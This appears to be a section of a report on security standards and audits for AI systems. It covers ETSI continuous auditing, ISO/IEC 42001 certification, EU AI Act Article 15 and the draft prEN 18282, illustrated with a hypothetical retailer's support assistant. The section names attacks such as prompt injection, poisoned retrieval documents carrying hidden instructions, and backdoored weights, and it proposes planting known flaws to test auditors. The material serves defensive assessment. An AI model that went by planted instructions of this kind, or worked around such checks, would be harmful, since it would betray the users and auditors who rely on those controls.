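ETSI's technical specification TS 104 008, *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), describes automated, ongoing assessment of quality, safety, transparency and governance as well as security. In its announcement of the specification, ETSI (2026) argued that audits at a single point in time are no longer sufficient for systems that developers keep updating and retraining.

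For the support assistant, software could recompute the hash of the live weights every hour and compare the refund limits with the approved values. It could also rerun a library of known attacks after each change to the system prompt. The comparison would quickly catch a refund limit that an engineer raised for a test and forgot to restore. Automated checks would be much less effective against new attacks, so they can replace some of an auditor's routine work but not the specialists who invent attacks.

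### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

A business customer may ask the retailer for a certificate instead of test results. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and reviews an organisation uses to manage its use or development of AI. The organisation assesses its risks, chooses controls and compares them with a list in the standard. It then explains in a "statement of applicability" which listed controls it uses and which it leaves out.

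Independent certification bodies, not ISO or IEC, issue the certificates, usually for three years with a check every year. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for these bodies. It adds AI-specific rules to the general standard for certifiers of management systems, including what auditors need to know and how much time they should spend. This should make certificates from different bodies easier to compare.

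In the retailer's case, a certifier could confirm that the company assesses its suppliers, that a named person approves changes to the assistant and that staff investigate incidents. This is useful because controls tend to lapse when no one is responsible for them. But the certifier doesn't have to attack the assistant or search its weights for a backdoor. The retailer could identify prompt injection as a risk, decide to accept it, record the decision properly and still receive the certificate.

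The certificate's scope needs close reading, because it might cover the department that builds the fraud detector but not customer service. If the base model's publisher has a certificate, it covers how that company manages its work, not the retailer's fine-tuning. A customer concerned about security could ask the retailer for the scope, the statement of applicability and the latest penetration test report. A certificate for ISO/IEC 27001, the older standard on managing information security, would add some assurance about ordinary computer security, but it has much the same limits.

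### Article 15 and the draft European standard

Article 15 of the EU AI Act makes some of this work compulsory for high-risk AI systems, which must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to make a model err (evasion), attacks on confidentiality and model flaws. The article doesn't mention prompt injection by name.

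The retailer's assistant is probably not high-risk. According to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, the Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or serves one of several sensitive purposes, including recruitment, education, law enforcement and credit scoring. Customer service isn't among them. The retailer must still tell customers they are talking to an AI system, a duty that became enforceable on 2 August 2026. If the retailer later let the assistant decide who may pay in instalments, that could count as credit scoring and make Article 15 apply.

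European standards bodies are writing a standard, prEN 18282, to support Article 15. The draft appears in CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (May 2026). It covers the same five classes of threat as Article 15 and sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks in each class. "Control" here refers only to measures that limit an attack's consequences, a narrower meaning than in NIST's catalogue.

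The retailer could apply this scheme to its document store. It would prevent poisoning by restricting who can add documents, and detect it by comparing the store with an approved copy. It would respond by switching off refunds, resolve the problem by deleting the poisoned documents, and control the damage with the spending cap. Going through all five helps because companies often concentrate on prevention and have no plan for when it fails.

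The draft is unclear about where such an attack belongs. Its scope describes data poisoning as manipulation of the training data, but its definition also includes data used "during inference or retrieval processes". A stored document with a hidden instruction fits both that definition and the draft's definition of indirect prompt injection. The definition of poisoning comes from a draft of ISO/IEC 27090, and the note on the European committee's changes doesn't mention the words about retrieval. This suggests that ISO's draft, unlike NIST, also classified a poisoned document store as data poisoning.

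The draft gives generative AI much less space than the older threats. Its table of contents shows about one page on generative models, not divided into the five kinds of measure, and about three pages on evasion, which covers all five. A provider of a high-risk chatbot would therefore find detailed headings for attacks on an image classifier but far fewer for the attacks that most concern it. The draft also leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards, so an auditor who used only prEN 18282 could miss the malicious package in the retailer's table.

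Insiders are another uncertain case. The draft defines AI cybersecurity as resilience against "malicious third parties", a phrase that doesn't obviously include an employee who edits support tickets. The measures against data poisoning may still stop that employee, but a provider could argue that it had no duty to plan for insiders.

The draft has separate testing sections for resistance to poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality and red-team exercises, in which specialists imitate real attackers. Other sections cover what should trigger a test, what testers should assume an attacker knows, and what counts as passing. If the final text is specific on these points, auditors could compare test results much more easily.

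The committee states that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks. When a technique isn't reasonably attainable, it lets a provider use alternative measures, as long as the provider justifies them in its technical documentation. For example, a company that can't inspect a model's pre-training data might justify using strict runtime limits instead. This is realistic, but the auditor then has to judge the provider's argument, which is harder than checking a result.

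### The status of the standard and the law

A company can already use prEN 18282 as a guide, but following it doesn't bring the legal presumption of compliance under Article 40 of the Act until the Official Journal cites the finished standard. The European Commission's request for the standards describes this presumption. The draft went out for comment in May 2026, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 15 July as the end of the German comment period. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists the standard as still under development, along with the planned standards on logging, risk management and human oversight.

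The Official Journal has so far cited one standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as setting requirements for organisations that provide AI systems in any sector. The citation took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that providers who follow the standard are presumed to meet Article 17, which requires a quality management system. This presumption does not cover the security requirements in Article 15.

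CEN and CENELEC have also temporarily shortened their procedure. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that gets a positive result in the comment stage can skip the formal vote, and the committee deals with the comments in the next version. If the committee uses this route for prEN 18282, the conflict between its scope and its definition of poisoning might not be corrected until the second edition, even if a reader pointed it out in the comment stage.

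Outsiders also have trouble following the process. DIN sells the draft from €149.80. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, received one from people who had asked the Commission about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts on the AI committee. On 27 November 2026, she asked the Commission to improve transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The complaint matters for security because a cited standard largely determines what evidence a regulator will accept.

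The EU postponed its high-risk AI rules partly because the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to a European Parliament briefing reported in the Cypriot newspaper Politis' *Σε πλήρη εφαρμογή η Πράξη της ΕΕ για την ΤΝ*. Under the amending law, published as the Official Journal of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the rules for sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The law also simplifies documentation for small and medium-sized companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), so auditors may find less paperwork at the companies with the fewest security staff.

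Companies still have reasons to prepare now. A firm that can't show in 2026 where its training data came from may be unable to reconstruct the record in 2027. A provider that decides its system is not high-risk, although it serves one of the listed purposes, must document that decision before launch and give the documentation to the authorities on request. National law can add penalties. Mondaq reports that an Italian decree in force since 30 September 2026 introduces criminal penalties for failing to adopt required safeguards or human oversight in high-risk AI.

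In August 2026 the Commission also sent the companies that develop AI models requests for information about their security practices. The answers could help it check matters that customers can't see, such as who has access to a model's weights. The retailer could use the answers to choose a base model only if the Commission or the developers published them.

### Evidence of use in practice

It is hard to tell how many organisations follow this guidance. EN 304 223 does not require companies to announce that they have adopted it, so nobody can count its users from a register. Certificates for ISO/IEC 42001 are easier to count, but a certificate for one small team would count the same as one for a whole company.

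Surveys can reach companies without certificates, but they rely on what people know and are willing to admit. The survey by Plexal and GCSCC had a small sample, but even a larger survey would tend to underestimate the problem, because employees can't report dependencies they don't know about.

Direct measurements are more convincing, although each covers only one control. Kellas and colleagues studied pickle files, and Carlini and colleagues checked download tools. Both groups examined what people did and found that many weren't using an available control. But they looked at public repositories and tools, and a company may convert its files or add checks in private.

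Developers' own security reports are another kind of evidence. The high failure rates that Kurakin and colleagues published for their own company's models are fairly credible, because a company has little commercial reason to exaggerate them. Such reports help a buyer compare models, but developers choose what to publish, and they test the model without the buyer's documents, prompts and tools. A good result for the base model therefore doesn't prove that the retailer's assistant is safe, particularly since fine-tuning may have weakened the model's resistance.

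Research on gaps in the standards mostly compares documents, as Bezombes and colleagues did in 2023. ETSI (2025) published a gap analysis of its own programme. According to Cadzow's workshop presentation, the project compares the standards the AI Act needs with ETSI's planned work to find gaps and ways to fill them. Chang and colleagues used ratings instead.

These methods can show that a document omits a subject, but not whether companies handle that subject badly as a result, or whether an existing clause stops any attacks. The assessors also often have an interest in the outcome, as with Cisco's ratings and ETSI's review of its own plans. Comparisons also become outdated quickly, as with ETSI's analysis, which appeared in May 2025, a year before the draft of prEN 18282.

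A better study would measure what auditors find. Researchers could build several copies of the support assistant and plant a known flaw in each, such as an altered set of weights, an edited ticket or a refund function without a limit. They could give the copies to different auditors, with EN 304 223 as the standard, and record which flaws each auditor found and how long it took. The results would show which checks catch the flaws and whether two auditors applying the same requirement to the same system reach the same verdict.
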